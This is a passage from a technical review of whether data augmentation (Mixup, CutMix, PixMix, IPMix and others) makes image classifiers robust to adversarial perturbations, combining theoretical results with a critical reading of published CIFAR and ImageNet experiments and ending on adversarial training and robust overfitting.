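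Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give the exact condition for an attack to succeed against a linear classifier with b = 0. It succeeds if and only if ε times the dual norm of the weights is at least the absolute value of the score. The dual norm is the l1 norm for l-infinity attacks and the l2 norm for l2 attacks. They also consider an attacker who must preserve the score under the true rule, and therefore the true label. This attacker can exploit only the part of the learned weights that deviates from the true rule. For Gaussian data without label noise, the restriction has the same effect as shrinking the budget by a fixed factor. It offers little protection in high dimensions. For randomly misaligned weights and a fixed budget, the probability that a label-preserving attack exists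 approaches one as the dimension grows, under both l2 and l-infinity.

The factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values, holds for randomly chosen weights as well as weights of equal size, as *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows for linear classifiers. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the l2 result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is not too curved. He also considers an attacker who may choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, which is a case between random noise and an unrestricted attack. For a linear classifier, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With m = 48 and d = 3,072, that is only eight times as long.

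### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Stronger noise does expose the weakness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.078, or about 20 units on the 0–255 scale, would push the score of 10 below zero 1% of the time. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relation to predict where adversarial examples lie. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the l2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

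D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Randomized smoothing uses the same expression for its certified radius. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. The distance to that error was close to the linear prediction for most images, but not all. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an untargeted attack found another at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

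The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound for any classifier. If the error rate under noise, μ, is below one half, the median l2 distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary achieves this maximum. To keep the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 more than 0.5 away from any error, a classifier therefore needs an error rate below about three in ten million. Training on noise leaves the error rate far higher. With σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

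These are all l2 distances. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, dividing by √3072 gives the l-infinity distance, so 0.23 becomes about 1.1/255. To be safe at 8/255, such a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻⁶⁶ at σ = 0.1, and no test could measure a rate that low. But if only one weight is non-zero, the l2 and l-infinity distances are the same.

A defence that does not improve performance in noise may also fail against attacks. Several published defences that only masked gradients did no better than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise, so a noise test could have raised suspicion about them with little computation. The same test could also have wrongly raised suspicion about the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists small perturbations but does no better in noise.

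### How many noisy copies a margin needs

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, ask how many augmented points are needed to force a classifier's boundary away from the training data. The margin is the smallest l2 distance from a training point to the boundary. They assume that a flat boundary can separate the two classes and that training can return any flat boundary that separates the original and augmented points. The guaranteed margin is the margin of the worst such boundary. Without augmentation it is zero, because some separating boundary touches a training point.

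In d dimensions, at least d + 1 augmented points are needed to guarantee a positive margin, which is 3,073 points for CIFAR-10 images. The same number can guarantee the best possible margin if the developer places the points perfectly, but that requires already knowing the best boundary. If every new point must stay within a fixed distance of an original one, some datasets need at least as many new points as original ones.

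Random placement is much less efficient. Suppose each copy lies at distance r from its original in a random direction, and there are M copies in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guaranteed margin is no more than

r · √( (2 ln M + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d ).

For 10 million CIFAR-10-sized copies and δ = 1%, this is 0.12r. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.5r would take about 10¹⁶⁵ copies. The number of copies needed grows exponentially with d because a random direction almost never points straight at the boundary.

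For the same reason, the noise can be much longer than the best possible margin γ without pushing copies across the best boundary. Rajput and colleagues show that a radius of up to roughly γ√(d/ln N) is safe, where N is the number of copies per image. With noise of about this length, around d² copies per image guarantee a margin that is a fixed fraction of γ. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, one choice of settings uses noise about ten times as long as γ and 9.4 million copies of every image, and guarantees a margin of about 18% of γ. This calculation assumes that an unspecified constant in the theorem is below 3,072. With even longer noise, the copies of the two classes can mix so much that no flat boundary separates them.

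The minimum of d + 1 points also applies to l-infinity, since a boundary that touches a point has zero distance from it in every norm. The positive guarantees lose a factor of √d when converted from l2 to l-infinity. Bishop showed in 1995, in a result that Rajput and colleagues cite, that training with noise acts on average like a penalty on large weights. For a linear model with squared error, the penalty is σ²Σwᵢ². It limits the l2 norm of the weights, whereas the effect of an l-infinity attack depends on their l1 norm. With 3,072 weights and an l2 norm of 1, the l1 norm can range from 1 to about 55.

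Rajput and colleagues obtain similar rates for some nonlinear classifiers, including nearest-neighbour ones. Their analysis does not cover crops, flips or rotations, which can move an image far in l2 distance. The guarantees also apply to the worst boundary that fits the data, and real training may well find a better one.

### Mixup as a gradient penalty

Mixup moves images towards other images instead of in random directions. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that this approximately adds a penalty on the network's gradient. Its robustness results are for two classes, with labels y of 0 and 1. The network outputs a logit f(x), and g is the probability it gives to class 1.

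1. The loss is linear in the label. An image with a blended label therefore has the same average loss as one that keeps the label of either source image, with probabilities equal to their shares. Mixup is thus equivalent to keeping the label of xᵢ and moving the image to xᵢ + a(xⱼ − xᵢ), where xⱼ is another random training image. The fraction a is usually small. If Mixup draws its blending ratio uniformly, a averages 1/3.
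2. A Taylor expansion in a gives the ordinary loss plus terms that contain the gradient ∇f. In the simplest case, the average training image is zero and the network classifies xᵢ correctly. The first-order term is then E[a] · |g − y| · ‖∇f‖₂ · ‖xᵢ‖₂ · |cos|, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image.
3. To first order, an l2 attack of length η adds η · |g − y| · ‖∇f‖₂ to the loss. This is the same expression with η = E[a] · ‖xᵢ‖₂ · |cos|. Zhang and colleagues show that the second-order terms also fit the bound.

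The approximate Mixup loss is therefore an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss for l2 attacks up to a length that depends on the smallest cosine in the training set. The bound extends to l-infinity attacks with budget ε if this length is at least ε√d.

Such a length is hard to reach. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixel values is about a quarter of their range, so rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 turns a budget of 8/255 into about 0.125. If a averages 1/3, the bound covers the whole l-infinity ball around an image of typical length only when the cosine is at least 0.38. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues saw the cosines grow during training, but in a small network with ten-dimensional inputs. The smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06, and the cosines for several points exceeded 0.8.

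The Taylor approximation is a more serious limitation. The linear classifier with a score of 10 has an ordinary logistic loss of about 0.00005. An l2 attack of length 1.74, enough to cover the l-infinity ball at 8/255, lowers the score to −86 and raises the true loss to 86, but the second-order approximation of the adversarial loss is only 0.2. A low Mixup loss can therefore guarantee a low *approximate* adversarial loss while the attack still succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found their approximation of the Mixup loss accurate on a simple two-dimensional dataset, but that does not show that the approximation of the adversarial loss is accurate at large attack budgets.

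The theorems also assume logistic regression or a fully connected network with ReLU or max-pooling, and in practice they apply once the model classifies every training image correctly. They bound the loss on training images, not test images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Mixup can help against small attacks, typically single-step ones such as FGSM. They leave open whether Mixup combined with adversarial training would resist PGD.

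### Flat minima

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, present a theory that covers a wider range of augmentations, though not Mixup or others that change labels. They start from the fact that a small change to an image can have the same effect on a network's output as a small change to the network's parameters. If augmented copies fill a ball around every training image and the network has zero loss on all of them, then the loss also stays low when the parameters change slightly, a property called a flat minimum. They use this flatness to derive a tighter bound on the error on data that differ from the training data, among which they include adversarial attacks.

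The theory gives little reason to expect augmentation to lower worst-case risk in practice. It assumes copies in every direction around an image, but Yoo and Yoon measured only how far away the copies were, finding about 10% of AugMix copies on CIFAR-100 within an l2 distance of 0.5. AugMix has only a modest number of random settings per image, so its copies miss almost all directions in 3,072 dimensions. Gaussian noise does reach every direction, but zero loss on every possible noisy copy is a much stronger condition than zero loss on the copies drawn in training, and the linear classifier still failed under attack after classifying 10 million copies correctly.

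The error bound also includes a term for the difference between the training distribution and the new one. If an attack turns nearly every image into one that would almost never occur under the training distribution, this term alone is close to 1, so the bound does not rule out even an error rate near 100%.

Yoo and Yoon's own tests fit these doubts. Under l-infinity PGD attacks, all their networks had error rates above 98% on four datasets, and no augmentation lowered the error by more than 0.34 percentage points. The l2 results were mixed. PixMix lowered the error by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 5.7 points on Tiny ImageNet.

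### How augmentation can raise both risks

Augmentation can even do harm. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* describes a case in which the family of classifiers is too simple to fit the truth, so even the best classifier in it gets some images wrong. If augmentation adds many points around those images, training may give those points too much weight and choose a classifier that is worse overall.

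For example, suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier must answer "A" below some threshold and "B" above it. The data consist of 45 A's at 1, 45 B's at 3 and 10 unusual A's at 5. The best threshold is 2, which misclassifies only the 10 unusual A's. Now add nine slightly shifted copies of each unusual A. On the augmented data, a threshold of 2 makes 100 errors, while a threshold of 6 makes only 45. Training therefore gives a threshold of 6, and the misclassification risk on the original data rises from 10% to 45%. An attack with a budget of 0.5 cannot push any correctly classified point across either threshold, so the adversarial risk also rises from 10% to 45%. The example holds for both the l2 and l-infinity norms, which are identical when the input is a single number.

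The example shows that augmentation does not always lower adversarial risk. It is less informative about large neural networks, which can usually fit both ordinary and unusual training images.

### Robust and non-robust features

The margin and Mixup results treat the training images as fixed points. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look instead at which patterns in the images a network learns to use. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of −1 and +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

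E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. The definitions apply to any set of perturbations, including l2 and l-infinity balls. The linear classifier's score is an example, apart from its scale. If the score averages 10 for one class and −10 for the other, it predicts the label well, but an attack at 8/255 can shift it by 96 and reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not an attack can reverse that correlation.

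To test whether non-robust features are real patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might get a tiny perturbation and the label "cat". A new network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set when the target classes were random. Some of this accuracy could come from robust features, because the perturbations may have changed them slightly too. In a second version, every image of one class got the same new label, so relying on robust features would lead to wrong answers on the test set. The new network still reached 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

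They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network, the resulting network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The content of the training data can therefore matter as much as the training method.

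Ilyas and colleagues analyze adversarial training in a model with two Gaussian classes. The directions in which the data vary little are very informative, but a small l2 perturbation along them has a large effect. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat these directions as more variable than they are, so it relies on them less. This result covers only l2 attacks.

On this account, augmentation lowers adversarial risk only if it makes non-robust features less useful during training. Flips and crops leave most fine texture intact, so they should do little. Mixup blends a linear feature in the same ratio as the label, so the feature stays just as predictive. Strong noise should help more. At σ = 8/255, noise adds a standard deviation of only 1.7 to the linear score, so the sign of a score of 10 or −10 remains almost perfectly reliable. At σ = 0.4, the upper limit in Ford and colleagues'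 training, the noise adds a standard deviation of 22, and the sign is right only about 67% of the time, so training should favor other features. Augmentation may also help a network learn non-robust features better, which would raise clean accuracy without necessarily adding any robustness.

Adversarial training directly discourages models from using non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) analyses l2 attacks on models trained to reproduce their input, and attributes the loss of these features to the penalty for each feature that the attack flips. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features occur in biomedical images as well as in everyday photographs.

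Researchers still dispute how much the account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since truly useful features should also be enough to learn good image representations. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots that come from a particular network's weights rather than any predictive pattern in the data. Even if augmentation removed every non-robust feature from the training images, these blind spots could remain.

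## Experiments with augmentation in ordinary training

The paper that introduced Mixup reported that the method makes networks more robust to FGSM, the one-step attack. Papers on CutMix and on Manifold Mixup, which blends values in a network's hidden layers instead of pixels, later reported similar gains. There is reason to doubt the original result because FGSM is a weak attack and because, as *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* points out, the Mixup networks had also trained on classically augmented images.

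### What PGD does to the FGSM gains

*The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both attacks on WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracy under attack for two of them.

| Dataset | Training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 4.60% | 0.43% |
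| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 21.43% | 6.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | CutMix | 23.43% | 4.89% |
| SVHN | Standard | 38.78% | 9.78% |
| SVHN | Mixup | 53.64% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | CutMix | 62.26% | 5.35% |

On CIFAR-10, Mixup leads standard training by 17 points under FGSM but by only 6 under PGD. On SVHN, it leads by 15 points under FGSM but trails by 8 under PGD.

Much of the FGSM gain seems to come from Mixup's divided, or "soft", labels, which discourage extreme confidence. When Wang and colleagues kept the blended images but removed the soft labels, accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.14% to 3.91%, slightly below the 4.60% of standard training. Soft labels without mixing raised the standard network's accuracy to 16.67%. The CutMix row looks like a copying error, since its results with soft labels are identical to Mixup's, but the Mixup result doesn't depend on it.

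The CIFAR-100 results are harder to trust. The Mixup network had 15.15% accuracy under PGD but only 7.53% under FGSM, and the standard network shows the same pattern. With equal budgets and sensible settings, PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much as the single-step FGSM. Either the budgets differed or PGD was badly tuned. Bad tuning would also cast doubt on Mixup's remaining lead on CIFAR-10.

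### Mixup on its own

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* compared Mixup, classical augmentation and images from two kinds of GAN, using ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Each network trained with only one of these, for 200 passes over the training set. The researchers varied the probability of augmenting an image from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained three networks for each setting. Classical augmentation meant flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation. The GANs supplied 200 images for every training image, one for each pass.

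All networks were then tested against PGD with 10 and with 100 steps, using l-infinity budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 7.7/255, 12.8/255 and 25.5/255). They were also tested against l2 attacks with budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

These experiments show that a lower ordinary error rate does not guarantee lower adversarial risk. Mixup lowered the ordinary error rate, though by less than classical augmentation, which reached the best error of 5.39% at a probability of 0.8. Under attack, however, Mixup networks had the highest risk in every test, in both norms, and the risk rose as Mixup was used more often. GAN images made almost no difference to ordinary error, but the networks trained with them were among the most robust.

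More classical augmentation lowered the risk under l-infinity attacks but raised it under l2 attacks with 100 steps. The l-infinity comparison can show only small differences, because its smallest budget is close to 8/255, where Shafahi and colleagues had measured 0% accuracy for an ordinary network. The clearest gap between Mixup and the other methods appeared under the weaker l2 attacks with 10 steps.

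### Each method alone and with classical augmentation

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues followed up in 2024 with smaller budgets and more methods. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix, Cutout or images from a diffusion model. The diffusion images were available only for CIFAR-10, where each one replaced a training image of the same class. They tested each method at ten probabilities from 0.1 to 1, alone and with classical augmentation, and averaged the results over three networks.

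The attack was PGD with 100 steps. The main results use an l-infinity budget of 1/255 and an l2 budget of 0.1, chosen to be just large enough to show differences between the networks. The table compares each method with no augmentation.

| Method | Risk under attack, alone | Risk under attack, with classical | Clean accuracy, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | much lower | – | much higher |
| Mixup | much higher | slightly lower | slightly lower |
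| Manifold Mixup | much higher | slightly lower | much higher |
| CutMix | much higher | slightly lower | much higher |
| Cutout | slightly higher | much lower | slightly higher |
| Diffusion images | about the same | slightly lower | much lower |

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation. Their results also suggest that Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix reduce the benefit of classical augmentation. Classical augmentation alone lowers the risk a lot, but when any of these mixing methods is added, the risk is only slightly lower than with no augmentation. Cutout is the only addition that preserves the benefit.

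The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the combined runs always applied classical augmentation with probability 0.5, while the runs with classical augmentation alone used probabilities from 0.1 to 1. This probably matters little, since changing the probability made little difference to the results in the latter runs.

The probability of applying the augmentation had a large effect on Mixup and CutMix. When either method was used alone, the risk under attack rose as more of the training images were mixed. Most earlier papers tested a single probability, usually 0.5 or 1, so they could not have shown this trend. Cutout was the only method that the probability hardly affected.

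Mixup's effect on clean accuracy also differed from the 2020 result. It slightly reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 but had improved that of ResNet-50.

### What newer methods add to crops and flips

Few developers train image classifiers without augmentation, so it is more useful to know what a method adds to the usual crops and flips. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this for PixMix and several other methods, using a baseline that includes both. All the CIFAR networks were 40-layer wide residual networks (WRN-40-4), and the attack was PGD with 20 steps at 2/255. AutoAugment, one of the methods in the table, searches for the combination of image changes that gives the best validation accuracy.

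| Training | CIFAR-10 clean error | CIFAR-10 error under attack | CIFAR-100 error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| AugMix | 4.3% | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 82.1% | 92.9% |

Cutout and AutoAugment gave the lowest clean error on CIFAR-10 and the highest error under attack. Mixup and CutMix were also worse than the baseline under attack, and only AugMix and PixMix were better. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each error rate under attack is at most 0.4 points, so sampling error alone can't explain most of these gaps. On ImageNet, however, attacks with the same budget of 2/255 reduced every tested model to zero accuracy.

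The final version of the paper gives two baselines for CIFAR-100, 96.5% in its summary table and 96.8% in the fuller tables. The summary table lists a 3.9-point improvement for PixMix, which is consistent with the 96.8% baseline, but the changes it lists for Mixup and CutMix are consistent with 96.5%. The higher baseline is probably right, and the methods rank in the same order with either one.

PixMix's gain depends heavily on which pictures it mixes in. On CIFAR-100, fractals alone gave an error of 95.5% under attack, barely better than the baseline, while feature visualisations alone gave 91.5%. A slower variant, which computed new feature visualisations from the current network during training, lowered the error to 90.6%. Like adversarial training, this variant uses the current network to compute training images, but it doesn't search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The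 similarity may be why it did best, but the experiment doesn't test this.

*IPMix* (2023), by Huang, Bao and colleagues, extends the approach. It mixes fractals into the whole image or into patches, adds ordinary image changes such as brightness and sharpness, and keeps the original label. Under the same attack used to test PixMix, with 20 steps at 2/255, the CIFAR-100 error was 96.8% for the baseline, 96.9% for Mixup, 97.4% for CutMix, 91.3% for PixMix and 89.4% for IPMix. Mixup and CutMix therefore ranked low again in a test by a different group.

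The choice of network mattered more than these differences. With IPMix on CIFAR-10, the error under attack was 74.4% for WRN-40-4, 80.0% for ResNet-18 and 93.2% for ResNeXt-29. That is a spread of almost 19 points from one augmentation method, compared with 14 points between the best and worst methods in the PixMix comparison. The ranking of methods can change with the network too. In a small vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches, AugMix had an error of 80.3% under attack on CIFAR-10. PixMix had 91.0%, almost the same as the 91.3% of the unmodified baseline. (The column headings for attacks and prediction consistency seem to be swapped in the transformer table.)

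Huang and colleagues also removed parts of IPMix one at a time. Removing the whole-image changes lowered the CIFAR-100 error under attack from 89.4% to 87.8% but raised the clean error from 19.4% to 20.1%. So more variety in the training images can slightly reduce robustness, even within a method that improves it overall.

A much larger gain comes from a method that Wang and colleagues call the Universal Adversarial Augmenter. It works in two stages:

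1. A generator network learns to produce perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value that raise a classifier's loss. The program gives this classifier new random weights at the start of every pass, so the generator can't specialise in one set of weights.
2. The generator's weights are then fixed, and a new classifier trains on the images it perturbs.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 92.29% clean accuracy, 48.83% under PGD and 46.92% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. Both accuracies under attack are higher than the 44.04% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack. It would be surprising if a generator trained against random networks did better than a search against the current model. On CIFAR-100, the new network's accuracy was higher under PGD (30.46%) than under FGSM (19.50%), the same suspicious pattern as in the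 other networks. The new network needs a test with AutoAttack, including the black-box Square Attack, before its scores can serve as estimates of adversarial risk.

### How the baseline decides the result

Most of the disagreement about mixing methods comes from differences in baselines. Suppose the risk at some small budget is 90% with no augmentation, 65% with classical augmentation, and 75% with classical augmentation plus Mixup. A paper that compares the combination with no augmentation will report that Mixup lowers the risk by 15 points, while one that uses classical augmentation as its baseline will report that Mixup raises it by 10 points. Both measurements are correct, but only the second isolates Mixup's contribution.

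These invented numbers follow the pattern that Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found at 1/255. The results at 2/255 also fit this pattern, since Mixup and CutMix did slightly worse than crops and flips in both the PixMix and IPMix comparisons. A developer who already uses classical augmentation has no good reason to add either method to improve l-infinity robustness.

Baselines don't explain why Cutout kept the full benefit of classical augmentation in the 2024 experiments but raised the error by almost five points in the PixMix comparison. The two studies used different networks and budgets, and the 2024 version of classical augmentation included rotations and colour changes. Mixup's six-point lead under PGD on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 experiment is also unexplained, but it is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are doubtful.

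Like classical augmentation, AugMix, PixMix and IPMix improved robustness, at least for the wide residual networks and at 2/255. All three keep the original label, but that can't fully explain the improvement, since Cutout and AutoAugment also keep it and did worse than the baseline.

All of these studies measured risk mainly with PGD, which may not be equally strong against every network. Soft labels and mixed images change the scale of a network's logits, so AutoAttack's scale-free loss would give a fairer comparison. Differences of one or two points between methods could easily change with that loss.

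### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that almost every student gets the lowest possible score, and the scores don't distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. The same happens to robust accuracy when the perturbation budget is large compared with the distance from most images to the nearest error.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also ran their attacks at larger budgets, where the differences between their networks nearly disappeared. The table gives the approximate range of risk under attack across all methods and probabilities.

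| l-infinity budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60–95% | 84–100% |
| 2/255 | 88–100% | 95–100% |
| 4/255 | 98–100% | 99.5–100% |
| 8/255 | 99.7–100% | 99.8–100% |

At 8/255, the best of the CIFAR-10 networks resisted the attack on only about 25 of 10,000 test images, so differences between networks could depend on a few unusual images or on the attack's starting point. The test is also uninformative when the budget is very small. With an l2 budget of 0.01, the risk on CIFAR-10 was 6 to 22%, little more than the ordinary error rate.

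A gain at a small budget is therefore weak evidence of a gain at 8/255. PixMix roughly doubled robust accuracy at 2/255, from 8.7% to 17.9%. At that budget, the baseline still correctly classified 9.1% of the images it had classified correctly without an attack, and PixMix 18.7%. If each further increase of 2/255 left the same fraction of the remaining images correctly classified, robust accuracy at 8/255 would be 0.007% for the baseline and 0.12% for PixMix, and PixMix's lead would shrink from nine points to about a tenth of a point. The true curves needn't follow this rule, but the 2024 measurements and those of Yoo and Yoon show a similar collapse.

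The gains at small budgets do show that some images lie further from the nearest error than before. But a network that resists changes of one unit per pixel value may still fail on nearly every image when the attacker can change each value by up to eight.

### Does the augmented data explain the risk?

Both studies by Eghbal-zadeh's group looked for the cause in the augmented images themselves. The 2020 study used influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image had more weight. The influence of a training image x on a test image t is

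I(x, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

The researchers computed these scores for 50,000 original and 50,000 augmented training images on 200 test images and their perturbed versions. For every method, the scores of augmented images had a wider range. This is probably because the network trains on the same original images many times and fits them closely, so their gradients are small, while every augmented image is new.

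*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* also reports that Mixup images have more negative scores on perturbed test images and interprets this as harm. By the formula above, however, a negative score means that giving the training image more weight would *lower* the test loss. Unless the program used the opposite sign, the result suggests that Mixup images help. The finding that augmented images have more influence doesn't depend on the sign, but it also holds for classical augmentation, so it can't explain why Mixup is worse.

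In their 2024 study, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks exploit predictive but fragile patterns. They combined 10,000 images from the training set that Ilyas and colleagues had built from robust features, 10,000 from the set built from non-robust features, and 10,000 produced by one augmentation method. They used a pretrained network to reduce every image to 100 numbers, then found each augmented image's nearest neighbour.

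| Augmentation | Nearest neighbour also augmented | In the robust set | In the non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 77.8% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Cutout | 61.8% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion images | 43.4% | 17.7% | 38.8% |
| Mixup | 27.5% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CutMix | 16.2% | 30.1% | 53.7% |

Mixup and CutMix, the methods with the highest risk, have the most neighbours in the non-robust set. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that Mixup and CutMix images contain more fragile patterns, but CutMix also has the most neighbours in the robust set. The methods differ mainly in how often an augmented image's nearest neighbour is another augmented image.

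With those cases left out, the non-robust set supplies 60% of the remaining neighbours for classical augmentation, 64% for CutMix, 73% for Mixup and 74% for Cutout. CutMix is now close to classical augmentation, and Cutout, which did only slight harm, has the highest share. The measurement therefore gives little support to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. That account also suggests little benefit from crops and flips, so it does not easily explain why classical augmentation helped so much at 1/255.

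### Roughness measures the average, not the worst case

The 2020 study introduced another measure, prediction-change stress, which the 2024 study renamed "decision-function roughness". It takes random points at a fixed distance r from each test image and counts how often the prediction changes:

roughness = average over images of the share of random points y with f(y) ≠ f(x).

The 2020 study drew 1,000 points per image. Stress was lowest around the original training images. Around test images, it was higher for Mixup than for the other methods. The gap narrowed as the radius grew from 0.25 to 2. In the 2024 study, networks with rougher decision functions also had a higher risk under attack. According to both papers, the measure approximates prediction-change risk when the images have many dimensions and the test sample is large.

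Sampling the surface of a high-dimensional ball is nearly the same as sampling the whole ball, because almost all of its volume lies near the surface. This argument for the approximation only concerns where to place the random points. Prediction-change risk is the share of images for which at least one point in the ball changes the prediction, whereas roughness is the average share of points that change it. If 80 of 100 images each have a different prediction at 1% of the surrounding points, the prediction-change risk is at least 80% and the roughness is 0.8%. Testing more images makes both figures more precise but doesn't bring them closer together.

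The measured gap is of this size. On CIFAR-10, random points at a distance of 0.1 changed the prediction about 0.3 to 1% of the time. PGD succeeded on roughly 50 to 90% of the images with an l2 budget of 0.1, and on 60 to 95% with an l-infinity budget of 1/255. Random steps rarely point towards the boundary because of the same √d factor that makes noise much weaker than an attack.

A simple calculation suggests why the two quantities nevertheless rise together. Suppose every boundary is flat and the distances from the images to the boundary are spread evenly, with a density of ρ images per unit of distance, as a share of the total. An l2 attack with budget r changes the prediction for every image within r, which is a share of ρr. A random step of length r moves towards the boundary by an amount with standard deviation r/√d, so it has a fair chance of crossing only for images that are already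 very close. The average share of changed predictions is then

ρ · (r/√d) / √(2π).

Dividing this by ρr gives a ratio of 1/√(2πd), or about 1/139 for CIFAR images. Attack success of 50 to 90% should then correspond to a roughness of 0.36 to 0.65%, close to the measured range on CIFAR-10. In effect, roughness measures the share of images that are almost on the boundary, and a network with many such images tends to have many others within reach of an attack.

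The ratio is not reliable enough to convert one measure into the other. On CIFAR-100, the l2 attack succeeded on about 70 to 95% of images, so the calculation predicts a roughness of 0.5 to 0.7%, but the measured values were 1 to 4.5%. The CIFAR-100 images are probably not spread evenly, and the boundaries may not be flat.

Roughness has the practical advantage of needing no gradients. If a network has low risk under PGD but unusually high roughness for its dataset and architecture, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking and run a stronger attack.

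## Experiments with augmentation in adversarial training

In ordinary training, any robustness the network acquires has to come from augmentation, which provides almost none against perturbations of size 8/255. Adversarial training already teaches a network to resist attacks on its training images, so augmentation only has to help that resistance carry over to new images.

### From the training objective to the risk

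The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues minimises the expected worst-case value of the loss L within the ball. If L were 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this expectation would be the adversarial risk itself. Gradient methods cannot minimise that loss, because a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no labels and the gradient is then zero. Training therefore uses cross-entropy, which still bounds the risk. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2 (about 0.69). The adversarial risk is therefore at most the expected worst-case loss divided by ln 2. For example, an expected loss of 0.3 guarantees a risk of at most about 43%.

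In practice, adversarial training approximates the maximum with a short PGD attack, often of ten steps, which may miss the worst perturbation. It approximates the expectation with an average over the training images, which the network may overfit. Augmentation mainly addresses this overfitting.

Many of the strongest networks use the TRADES variant, which splits the objective in two:

L(θ, X, Y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(X), f(X + δ) ).

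Here f gives the predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term penalises errors on clean images and the second penalises predictions that change under attack, so the terms roughly correspond to misclassification risk and prediction-change risk. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

### Robust overfitting

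Adversarially trained networks usually lose test accuracy if they train for a long time, whereas ordinary networks often don't. Training starts with a high learning rate, which makes the parameter updates large, and lowers it later. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on the test set peaks right after the first reduction in learning rate and then falls significantly as training continues, even though robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising.

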